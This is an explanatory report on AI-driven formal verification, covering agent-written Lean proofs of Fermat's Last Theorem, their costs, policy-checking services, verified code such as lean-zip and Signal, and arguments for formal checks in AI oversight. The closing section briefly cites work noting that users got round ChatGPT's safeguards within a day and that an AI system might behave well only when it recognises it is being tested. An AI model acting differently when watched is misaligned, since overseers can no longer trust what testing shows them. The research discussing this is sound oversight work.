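The prime number theorem approximates the number of primes up to *x* as *x* / ln *x*. People took a year and a half to formalise a version of it in the 2000s, according to Min and colleagues. In September 2025, the startup Math Inc. formalised a stronger version, which also bounds the approximation's error, in three weeks. Its AI agent wrote about 25,000 lines of Lean.

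This overstates what AI contributed. The human team of the 2000s worked in a different proof assistant and had to build much of the theory, while the AI agent could use what Mathlib contained by 2025. The agent also followed a blueprint, a plan in which experts had already split the argument into small lemmas. Min and colleagues stress that blueprints take experts a lot of time to write. Hales calls the result a "quasi-autoformalization" because people also had to help whenever the agent got stuck.

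Josef Urban's topology project needed much less preparation. *130k lines of formal topology in two weeks* (2026) describes how he gave James Munkres's textbook to ordinary coding agents, based on ChatGPT and Claude, and ran them in a loop with a fast proof checker. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026 they wrote 130,000 lines. The subscriptions cost about $100. Together with earlier work, this made 160,000 lines, covering a large part of the book's 241 pages on general topology. At Wiedijk's rate of a page a week, one person would need more than four years to formalise all 241 pages.

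The formal text has 160,000 lines for 241 printed pages. If a printed page has about 40 lines, that is about 17 formal lines per printed line, and more if one counts only the pages the agents had covered. Wiedijk's figure of four comes from compressed files, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but some of the difference is probably real. The proof of the Tietze extension theorem took more than 10,000 lines, although it fills only a few pages of the book.

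Much of the AI-written code in the formalisation of sphere packing in 24 dimensions was unnecessary. Math Inc. announced this formalisation of the solution by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators in March 2026, about a week after completing the one for eight dimensions. Hales reports that the 24-dimensional formalisation had about 500,000 lines, which later pruning reduced by about 60%, to about 200,000. The first version was about as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

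### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days in August 2026, using about 6 billion output tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the work, says that the final theorem depends on 29,511 others and that about 10.5 million of the lines are not automatically generated boilerplate.

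People wrote no mathematics for the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A researcher occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. But the agents drew on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's proof, used Mathlib as a base, and adapted 106 files from two existing projects, one of them Buzzard's at Imperial College London.

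The agents also built theory that Mathlib lacked, such as modular curves and Hecke algebras, two of the main tools of Wiles's proof. Min and colleagues had written that no method attempted to automatically formalise the layers of theory below a theorem, but this was out of date within months.

Organising the work also took effort. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. The agents succeeded when they used Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which. An agent can look up which statements are still unproved and prove one by assuming the statements it depends on, leaving other agents to prove those.

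Choosing the intermediate statements also took effort, because a false one wastes the work of every agent that tries to prove it. Agents therefore checked one another's statements before starting on the proofs. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before any agent had tried to prove it, another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had argued about only in general terms.

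The agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step that an agent had estimated at "weeks" took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an older proof already contained the hard part. Their estimates may have reflected how long such work used to take people.

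*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) reports a second run, in which a team of 1,000 agents with a newer model proved the theorem in 28.7 hours. The team produced about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as in the first run, and about 1.9 million lines of code, a seventh as many. One agent led the other 999, and they shared a database and a code repository. They worked without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them.

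This task was easier than the original because Anthropic gave the agents the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, a list of 60 statements ending with the theorem itself, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the first run. The first team had to work all of these out. So the second run shows what the proof costs once someone has chosen the definitions and milestones.

The second run took about a ninth as long as the first. It used about a third as many tokens and produced them about three times as fast, at about 70 million an hour instead of 23 million. Adding agents saves time by producing tokens faster, but it does not in itself save computation. According to Martin, when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor capacity.

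Smaller results need far fewer resources. In another experiment, Anthropic needed three days and three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

The table compares the projects. Lines are only a rough measure, because the proof assistants differ and AI-written code contains so much repetition.

| Project | Main human contribution | Time | Computation, where recorded | Lines |
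|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 20 work-years | 11 years | 5,000 processor-hours for the inequalities | 500,000 |
| seL4 | About 20 person-years | | | 200,000 |
| Prime number theorem, strong version | Blueprint, and help when the agent got stuck | 3 weeks | | 25,000 |
| Munkres's topology, main part | Setting up and running the agents | 2 weeks | About $100 in subscriptions | 130,000 |
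| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | | | | 500,000, later 200,000 |
| Fermat, first run | Occasional priorities | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens | 13 million |
| Fermat, second run | Definitions and list of statements, with 47 lemmas from the first run | 28.7 hours | 2 billion output tokens | 1.9 million |

### An estimate in money

Anthropic has not said what the first Fermat run cost, but its list prices allow an estimate. The run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.1 cost $50 per million output tokens, so the run's 6 billion output tokens would have cost a customer about $300,000, or about $10 for each of the 29,511 theorems. At the Fable 5.2 price of $40 per million, the second run would have cost about $80,000.

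These estimates leave out the tokens that the agents read, and an agent on a long project rereads a great deal. For Fable 5.2, rereading recently processed text costs $0.20 per million tokens, and reading new text costs $8. In the second run, rereading 100 tokens for every token written would have added $40,000, and reading ten new tokens for every token written would have added $160,000. The estimates also omit salaries, the failed early attempts, and the machines that compiled the code. But list prices include a profit margin, so Anthropic's own costs per token may have been lower.

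Buzzard has £1 million over five years to formalise a proof of the same theorem. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wonders whether Anthropic spent more than that in its 11 days. The $300,000 for output tokens is less than a third of his grant, so the total would exceed the grant only if the other costs were more than twice the cost of the output tokens. This is possible, but the list prices give no reason to think so.

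The two projects also differed in scope. Buzzard had promised a proof that only reduced the theorem to results known in the 1980s, which is less than Anthropic delivered. But he had also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, and to write a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which takes a different route from Wiles's. Xena guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to write such a document.

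### The costs that remain

Reading the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes almost no effort. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes a version that is four lines long and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader who has checked those lines can ignore the other 13 million. The two earlier examples from Xena take much more reading. The Hodge conjecture requires over 10,000 lines, because Mathlib lacks basic concepts such as the cycle class map, and the finite simple groups require about 5,600.

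If an expert can check 100 lines of definitions an hour, which is only a guess, checking the definitions would take 56 hours for the finite groups and 100 hours for the Hodge conjecture. Checking all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof at the same rate would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. The kernel checks proofs, so no one needs to spend those 65 years, but people still have to check the definitions. More computation will not change this unless people are willing to let a model read the definitions for them.

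**Running the checker.** A clean build of the first Fermat proof takes five hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, or about 560 core-hours. Xena found that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. It has about five times as many lines, so each line takes almost four times as long on average.

That is manageable for one theorem. But Hales quotes the leader of a new project who wants to translate all known mathematics into formal code and asks people to imagine a trillion lines. At the Fermat proof's rate, building a library that size once would take about 42 million core-hours. Code of Mathlib's quality would take about a quarter of that. De Moura says the present way of running independent kernels does not scale even to a billion lines.

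**Maintaining the code.** Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and a proof that compiled last month may fail after an upgrade. The most detailed figures come from an assessment that Claude wrote about two weeks after the first Fermat run and Anthropic published with the timeline. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, including 5,672 (19% of all the files) that needed individual repair. An AI agent can do the repairs, but someone has to pay for them after every upgrade to keep the proof running on the current version.

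Much of this fragility arises because each agent proved its statement in isolation. As a result, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Nearly a third of the text, by bytes, is generated instructions that keep each proof's environment fixed.

Mathlib would not accept the Fermat proof as it stands. The published code has no comments, and over 900 of its files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Mathlib's maintainers also want general theorems, but the agents proved the famous results along the way, including those of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, only in the special cases that the argument needs. Asher used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the original papers and found many such restrictions, but no mathematical error in the papers or the Lean code.

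The restrictions limit what anyone can build on the work, although they do not weaken the final theorem, since none of these results appear in its statement. A mathematician who needs Ribet's theorem for another purpose would have to generalise the agents' version or start again. Human review is also in short supply, which still limits how fast a library that people can trust and reuse can grow. Mathlib had more than 2,600 open proposals in mid-2026, and it expects contributors to understand everything in their proposals that an AI wrote.

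### A mathematician formalises his own papers

Most papers are far shorter than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and their authors do not have 1,000 agents. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) describes the effort required of an ordinary researcher. He took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in it. He had little programming experience and missed several lectures. Even so, about ten hours of classes taught him enough to later check with confidence that a language model had formalised his papers correctly.

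In February 2026 Taylor's colleague Jaume de Dios Pont, who had taught the course, suggested that language models could now write the Lean code. Within a month they had formalised two of their joint papers, but the work was hard and the code was very poor. By November, according to Taylor, the work was much easier, the code was much better, and more than a dozen people in his field had formalised their own papers. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has since produced several million lines.

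Taylor decides how much to do himself based on what he wants from the result. If he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, he lets the model write nearly everything. If he wants to explore how a proof or field fits together, he guides the definitions and statements. He thinks formalising by hand, to Mathlib's standard, still gives the deepest understanding, because it forces the author to look for the best way to state and prove each result.

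He also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has accepted one part, the authors can treat it as settled and take more risks with the others.

Here too, some of the necessary theory had not been formalised, but adding it took less work than it used to. Another colleague, David Muñoz-Lahoz, built a Lean library for Banach lattices, the subject several of them work on, and finished the core theory within two months. Later authors in the field can cite it, much as the Fermat agents could cite Mathlib.

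An enthusiast wrote this account, and it does not record how many hours the papers took, what the subscriptions cost or how many attempts failed. The mathematician spent the ten hours learning to read statements, not to write proofs. Reading statements is the skill a person still needs when a model does the rest, and this mathematician learned it in less time than Wiedijk estimated for formalising a single page.

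### Is formalising harder than solving?

For a long time, people who had tried both would have said that formalising a proof was harder than finding it. Whether it is depends on whether "harder" means taking longer, costing more or failing more often. The table compares the time or money spent on finding a proof with that spent on formalising it.

| Result | Finding the proof | Formalising it |
|---|---|---|
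| Kepler conjecture | People: planned in 1994, complete in 1998 | People: 11 years |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | People: a week after the eight-dimensional case, in 2016 | AI: announced about a week after the eight-dimensional case, in 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | People: about eight years, from 1986 to 1994 | AI: 11 days |
| Ten open problems solved by OpenAI | AI: about $2,000 in tokens for all ten | AI: done afterwards, cost not published |
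| Local smoothing conjecture | AI: proof on 18 October 2026 | AI: in Lean the next day |

Comparisons are fairest when people did both jobs or AI did both. The Kepler conjecture supports the old view, since the formalisation took more than twice as long as the search for the proof. The proof of seL4 took about nine times as much effort as designing and writing the program, although that compares proving with programming. The row on Fermat's Last Theorem is weak evidence either way, because it compares the speed of people in the 1990s with that of machines in 2026.

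The local smoothing conjecture is the clearest case of a fast formalisation. This 1991 problem concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture on how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and had the proof in Lean a day later. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Hales, a Lean proof also accompanied OpenAI's September announcement that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

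A delay of one day shows that formalisation no longer has to add years, or even weeks, to a major result. It does not prove that formalising took less work than solving. OpenAI may have used a great deal of computation during that day, and the models may have spent much longer than a day on the search.

Costs are harder to compare because the companies publish more about solving than about formalising. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find solutions to all ten problems cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. The model then formalised each solution, but OpenAI does not give the cost. For the larger release in October, Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. By either figure, the estimated $300,000 cost of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem would pay for finding hundreds of new results. The comparison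 is uneven because most of that money went into formalising decades of background theory, but a new result would cost as much to formalise if the library lacked as much of the theory it depends on.

The cost of solving problems should also include failed attempts. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model was given about 4,000 problems and at least partly solved 372. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, each success costs nearly 11 times the figure above, or about $1,100 to $11,000. Formalising is less risky, because a correct and complete proof guarantees that a formal one exists. Open problems offer no such guarantee, and Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years.

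Formalising loses this advantage when the written proof is wrong. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 1993, had a gap that took him a year to repair, with help from Richard Taylor. Anyone formalising that version would have reached the gap and had to repair it too. Current systems can fail even when a correct proof exists. For example, h1 could not prove 22 research problems in Lean, although people had already solved all of them in words. OpenAI released most of its October results without a complete Lean proof, which suggests either that its model could solve some problems more easily than it could formalise the solutions, or that OpenAI gave the formalisations less time.

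The old claim was therefore right about people, and it still holds for AI where the library lacks the necessary theory. Where the theory exists, formalising a new proof can now take a day, so the claim is no longer a good general rule. The work of formalising a proof is also becoming difficult to separate from the work of finding it. According to Anthropic, Claude now formalises many of its new results while it is still looking for the proof, and seems to use the partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

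## Deployed systems: checking answers against policies and software against specifications

Outside mathematics, the formal statement usually describes an organisation's rules or the intended behaviour of a program. Refund policies, for example, have no equivalent of Mathlib, so anyone who wants such a check has to write the formal statement first and keep it up to date.

### Turning a policy document into formulas

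The parental-leave rule mentioned earlier comes from the documentation for Automated Reasoning checks, an AWS service. An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, describe the service's two parts. The Policy Model Creator translates a policy document into formulas once, and the Answer Verifier then translates each chatbot answer and runs a solver on it.

The Policy Model Creator produces a policy model, which consists of SMT-LIB rules and a list of variables with English descriptions. It splits the source document into passages, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. If the output contains errors such as malformed syntax, the software returns them to the language model for correction. Two passages might use different variables for the same thing, such as `isRefundEligible` and `refundAllowed`, so the software groups variables with similar meanings and merges each group.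 A 274-page document, with about 500 tokens a page, produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

An expert can review the policy model before anyone uses it, though the service doesn't require this. The expert can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in stiff English generated from fixed templates, so no language model can misdescribe them. Automatic checks look for unused variables and contradictory rules. The expert can also write test questions with the expected verdicts, or have the solver generate test cases from the rules. If a handwritten test fails, the fault may lie in the rules or in the translation of the test. Solver-generated cases involve no translation, so if the expert disagrees with one, the fault can only be in the rules.

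An and colleagues tried this on Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel although their flight operated, but later grants refunds to several groups, including passengers who were denied boarding. The translation did not record the second rule as an exception to the first, so the two contradicted each other for anyone denied boarding. The service reported the contradiction and cited both rules.

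Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who waited and flew anyway can claim one. The airline has to decide what it meant before anyone can translate that sentence faithfully.

### Checking an answer

The Answer Verifier separates each answer's assumptions (the premises) from its conclusions. The solver then compares both with the policy model. The table lists the possible findings, with examples for the original leave rule. Under that rule, anyone who has at least 12 months' service and is not on probation may take leave.

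| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows | Ana may take leave |
| Invalid | The opposite follows | Ana may not take leave |
| Satisfiable | Neither follows | Ben may not take leave |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | An answer that takes for granted that Ana has no right to leave |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree | An answer in which "she" could mean Ana or Cara |
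| No translations | The policy model has no suitable variables | Leave is on full pay |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | |

Three language models translate each answer separately. For every claim of the form "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion", the solver counts how many of the three translations imply it. Translations with the same meaning therefore agree even if their formulas are written differently. In the park example, if two models translated the answer as "the visitor cannot enter" and the third as "the visitor can enter", the two claims would score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, the service accepts a claim only if all three translations imply it. Otherwise, it reports an ambiguous translation and shows two of the competing translations and a situation in which they differ.

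The three translations all use the same policy model, so their agreement does not protect against a mistake in the rules, such as "more than 12" instead of "at least 12".

### What "99% soundness" means

An and colleagues tested the service on questions about 59 documents from an existing dataset. They altered some of the correct answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 377 valid answers and 186 that were not valid. They ran each example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. No expert had reviewed the policy models they used.

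An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4%. They use the word for a measured rate, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, rather than for the logical property. The service made 10 wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, and one that approved everything would score 67%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report that the service confirmed 14.9% of valid answers.

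The table compares several methods, with all figures given as percentages. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of each method's approved answers that were wrong.

| Method | "Soundness" | Valid answers confirmed | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations agree | 99.4 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Service, two of three agree | 99.2 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
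| Service, one translation | 98.4 | 28.0 | 7.8 |
| Language model as judge, three out of three votes | 98.2 | 32.4 | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 97.1 | 55.0 | 7.3 |
| LINC | 99.9 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

An and colleagues chose their measure because customers wanted to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. But someone reading an approved answer needs the share of approvals that are wrong, shown in the last column. The service made far fewer wrong approvals than Claude, a plain language model (10 against 49), mostly because it approved far fewer answers of any kind. The share of its approvals that were wrong was only slightly lower (5.6% against 7.3%). That difference may be chance, because every example ran three times and the service's 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four examples.

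The last column also depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the test, the service approved 14.9% of the valid answers and 1.8% of the others. If those rates held for a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, about 0.6% of approved answers would be wrong, compared with about 11% for a chatbot that is right half the time.

When the solver doesn't confirm an answer, the chatbot can revise it using the solver's feedback, for instance by adding the condition on which the answer depends, or pass the question to a person. On human-reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself judged the revised answers, so this doesn't show that they were right. Its results on the 14 test questions that the documents don't answer are reassuring, though the sample is small. After up to 10 revisions, the service approved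 an answer to one of these questions, a panel of three language-model votes approved answers to nine, and three other methods approved answers to all 14.

### The cost of the policy model

Reviewing the Ryanair policy model took several person-hours. On 62 test items, the review raised the share of valid answers that were confirmed from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Only about a third of the items were held back during the review, so the others may have guided the corrections. With only 20 approvals, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

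Systems such as Logic-LM translate the rules afresh with every question, so an expert has nothing to review in advance. A policy model is reused for every later question, so an expert can review it before it goes into use. If that review takes 10 hours at $100 an hour, it adds $10 to each check over 100 questions, or one cent over 100,000. An and colleagues' customers handle thousands of conversations a day, so the initial review soon becomes a minor cost. Each check still requires three model calls and adds a delay of 5 to 15 seconds, and the model needs another review whenever the policy changes. A small employer whose staff ask about leave twice a week would probably do better to have someone look up the answers in the handbook.

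All of these figures come from the vendor. The altered dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the test, and An and colleagues concede that their mechanical alterations may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. They list uses of the service in education, finance and logistics. Adoption is some evidence that customers can bear the cost, but weak evidence of accuracy, since a customer may never notice a wrongly approved answer. The vendor's account of the service's failures is more credible, because the vendor has little reason to invent them. It reports trouble with numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and rules with unstated time limits. The closest outside evidence is the experiment on confidentiality agreements described earlier, in which a different system also wrongly approved fewer answers but left many cases undecided.

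### What a specification has to include

For software, the counterpart of the policy model is the specification, a formal statement of what a program is supposed to do. Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean program meets the specification:

```
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
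    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so the proof that the output is sorted is valid, even though the program is useless.

If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order and contain the same numbers as the input, it rules out a function that always returns an empty list, but still allows one that turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2]. The specification also has to require that each number occur as often in the output as in the input. For lists of numbers, correct order and matching counts leave only one possible output. These two conditions don't limit how long the program takes, and if the items were letters sorted by date, they wouldn't determine the order of two letters from the same day.

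A simple program can also serve as a specification. *Lean*, a set of slides (de Moura, 2026), gives the example of a function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. De Moura wrote a three-line version that was easy to read but could run out of memory on deep trees. He then told an AI model to write a version without that weakness and prove that both always give the same result. The model wrote 70 lines of code and proof, and anyone who understands the three-line version knows what the new one computes. This method works whenever someone can write a slow but obvious program for the task, which nobody can do for a requirement such as "an eavesdropper learns nothing".

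### Benchmarks for verified code

Three benchmarks from 2025 test whether models can write code together with a proof that it is correct. VERINA asks for the code, the specification and the proof. In the original results, quoted in the newsletter *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* (2025), the best model was OpenAI's o4-mini. With one attempt per task, it wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, an adequate specification for 51.0% and a valid proof for 3.6%. An adequate specification is neither too loose nor too strict, so about half of the model's specifications had a fault of the kind in the sorting example. CLEVER, which has 161 problems in Lean, also requires the model to write the specification before the code.

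In the largest benchmark, the model is given a specification and has to write only the code and the proof, a task that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues call vericoding in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to a solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver fails, whereas in Lean the model has to write the proof itself. That probably explains much of the gap, although the three sets also contain different problems. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference.

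Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny benchmark rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis by a contributor to that work, explains that 96% is the share of problems that at least one tested model solved. The best single model solved about 89%. The benchmark's tasks are also easier, because the model gets a finished program and only has to restore the missing hints.

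The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because in the following year provers went from failing most formal contest problems to solving nearly all of them. The projects below give a better idea of what AI can verify in 2026.

### lean-zip

In February 2026, an AI model without special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. De Moura reports that the result, lean-zip, passed the library's test suite and that the model then proved it correct. The main theorem is that, for any data *d* below one gigabyte and any compression level *ℓ*,

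decompress(compress(*d*, *ℓ*)) = *d*.

By June, a limit set by the caller had replaced the fixed one-gigabyte limit, according to slides from the Lean project. The slides describe the AI as working autonomously, so it presumably wrote the theorem statements as well as the proofs.

Taken alone, this theorem has the same weakness as the sorting specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. The project has further proofs about the compression format and the checksum, and the test suite gives some evidence that lean-zip works with ordinary zlib files.

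In April, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author had a Claude agent attack the program, first removing the theorems and documentation because the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two faults outside it.

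One bug was in lean-zip's code for unpacking ZIP archives, which had no theorems. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded content size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. Computers usually store such sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. For *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could write far more data than that into the space. Attackers often exploit such overflows to take control of a program. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

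A specification for the archive code could have exposed the crash, but more theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the overflow, because they all assume that the runtime is correct. Fuzzing found no faults in the verified code. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than it might seem, because fuzzers of this kind look for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language rules already prevent most of those in any program, proved or not.

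### Existing code and its assumptions

Verifying code that people already run is harder than rewriting a library in Lean. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to verify part of another compression library in its original C. Over 1,595 sessions, the agents completed 22 theorems in Rocq. These show that the functions they cover are memory-safe and partly establish that those functions compute the right results. People controlled the specifications, and agents could only propose changes to them. The work also exposed a case with empty input where the C standard does not define the program's behaviour. The theorems assume that callers meet each function's stated conditions and that the functions outside the proof behave as described.

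Rust code must be translated into Lean before Lean can check it. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use existing tools to translate cryptographic code used with Ethereum, take the mathematical definitions from public libraries, and have Aristotle and Aleph write the proofs. Lean's kernel would reject a faulty proof, but if the tools mistranslated the Rust code, the theorem would describe a different program and the kernel would not detect the error.

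Proofs about source code also assume that the compiler is correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for verification. The agents also wrote the specifications, which a person reviewed. An unverified compiler then turns the proved source code into the machine code that runs. The proofs also do not cover timing, which an attacker can sometimes use to work out a secret key, so the developers tested for timing leaks instead. They warn that when an agent writes both the code and its tests, both can rest on the same wrong assumption.

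### Signal

The most ambitious project so far concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. Researchers had already analysed the protocol's design. Signal's engineers keep formal models of its newest component and recheck them whenever the code changes, according to Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* (Cheval, Jacomme and Richards, 2026) analyses the part of the protocol that keeps changing the keys, including when messages arrive out of order. Such work can find flaws in the protocol, but a program may still implement a sound protocol incorrectly.

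Signal Shot, one of two separate efforts that address the code, is a public project run by Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO. Tegmark's (2026) slides, *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, describe its plan to verify the protocol and the individual functions separately and then connect them. People write the specifications, coding agents write the proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. For example, one function reduces a very large number modulo a prime *p*, storing it in five 64-bit pieces for speed. Its specification requires the output to equal the input modulo *p* and each piece to stay below a stated limit.

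Google DeepMind published the other effort in November 2026. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the compiled machine code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation. The proofs therefore assume that a formal description of the processor's instructions is correct, but not that the compiler is. Researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together, and experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The work took five people four weeks, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026). That is about 0.4 person-years, compared with roughly 20 for seL4, but it excludes the agents' computation and the time spent building the system.

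The theorems cover the exchange that starts a conversation and the mechanism that changes the key with every message. They assume an attacker who controls the network and the servers and can steal some keys. If the attacker steals a key, earlier messages stay secret, and later messages become secret again provided the attacker does not interfere with the next change of keys.

Some of the theorems assume perfect encryption, which reveals nothing to anyone without the key. Others allow for attackers who try to break the encryption, but only with conventional computers. Signal has added a component meant to restore secrecy even against quantum computers, but DeepMind proved only that this component does not weaken the protocol.

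According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a small program built around one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. It excludes group chats and the code that generates keys. The basic cryptographic functions have specifications but no proofs. The theorems assume that each person uses one device and already has the other's genuine identity key, and they do not cover leaks through timing or power use.

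To test whether the specifications would rule out real flaws, the researchers put two long-fixed vulnerabilities back into a copy of the code. The agents proved both versions insecure, which is much better evidence than a failure to prove them secure, since a prover can fail for many reasons. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code. The test covered only two known flaws, and a specification that rules out both could still miss others.

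DeepMind, like Amazon, reports on its own product, but it has published the specifications and proofs, so anyone with enough computing power can recheck them in Lean. By 14 November, the anoni.net community had found no report of anyone doing so. In a comment on Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), a reader asked who was going to read six million lines. Nobody has to read the proofs, but the result also depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications, definitions and processor description whose accuracy the kernel cannot check. At the earlier guess of 100 lines an hour for mathematical definitions, one expert would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to read them.

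## Arguments for and against relying on formal checks to oversee AI

The main reason to use formal checks to oversee AI is that they reduce how much people have to read. The Signal proofs, for example, are about 250 times as long as the specifications, definitions and processor description that people still have to read. Language models write faster than anyone can read, and a reviewer who skims a long argument can easily miss the step that fails. A checker examines every step, whoever wrote the proof, so people can use work from a model they don't trust.

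In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) calls the widening gap between what AI can do and what people can check "verification asymmetry". Taylor, who runs a company in this field, wants public, standardised tests that include formal checks of reasoning.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes that the verifier should check the answer and people should check the question. The essay grew out of a discussion in Miranda's lab about students who were sure they had found something with AI but could not explain why. Miranda accepts that checking the question is not trivial, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

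Miranda also suggests that mathematics could in principle express most of what people care about, even love. This is much less convincing. Mathematicians can tell whether a Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is faithful because they agree on what the theorem should say, but people don't agree on what makes a good relationship, so nobody could confirm that a formula for one was right.

### Guaranteed safe AI

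*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends formal checking from proofs to actions. Whether an action harms someone depends on what happens afterwards, so checking an action requires some account of its consequences. The proposal has three parts, each of which can be weak or strong.

| Part | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what could follow from the AI's output | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that provably agrees with the laws of physics |
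| Safety specification | Defines which outcomes are acceptable | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | A formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Shows that the output meets the specification in the model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

A check on an AI system should produce either a proof that the system is safe or an upper limit on its probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't do this, because it finds failures without showing that there are no others. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

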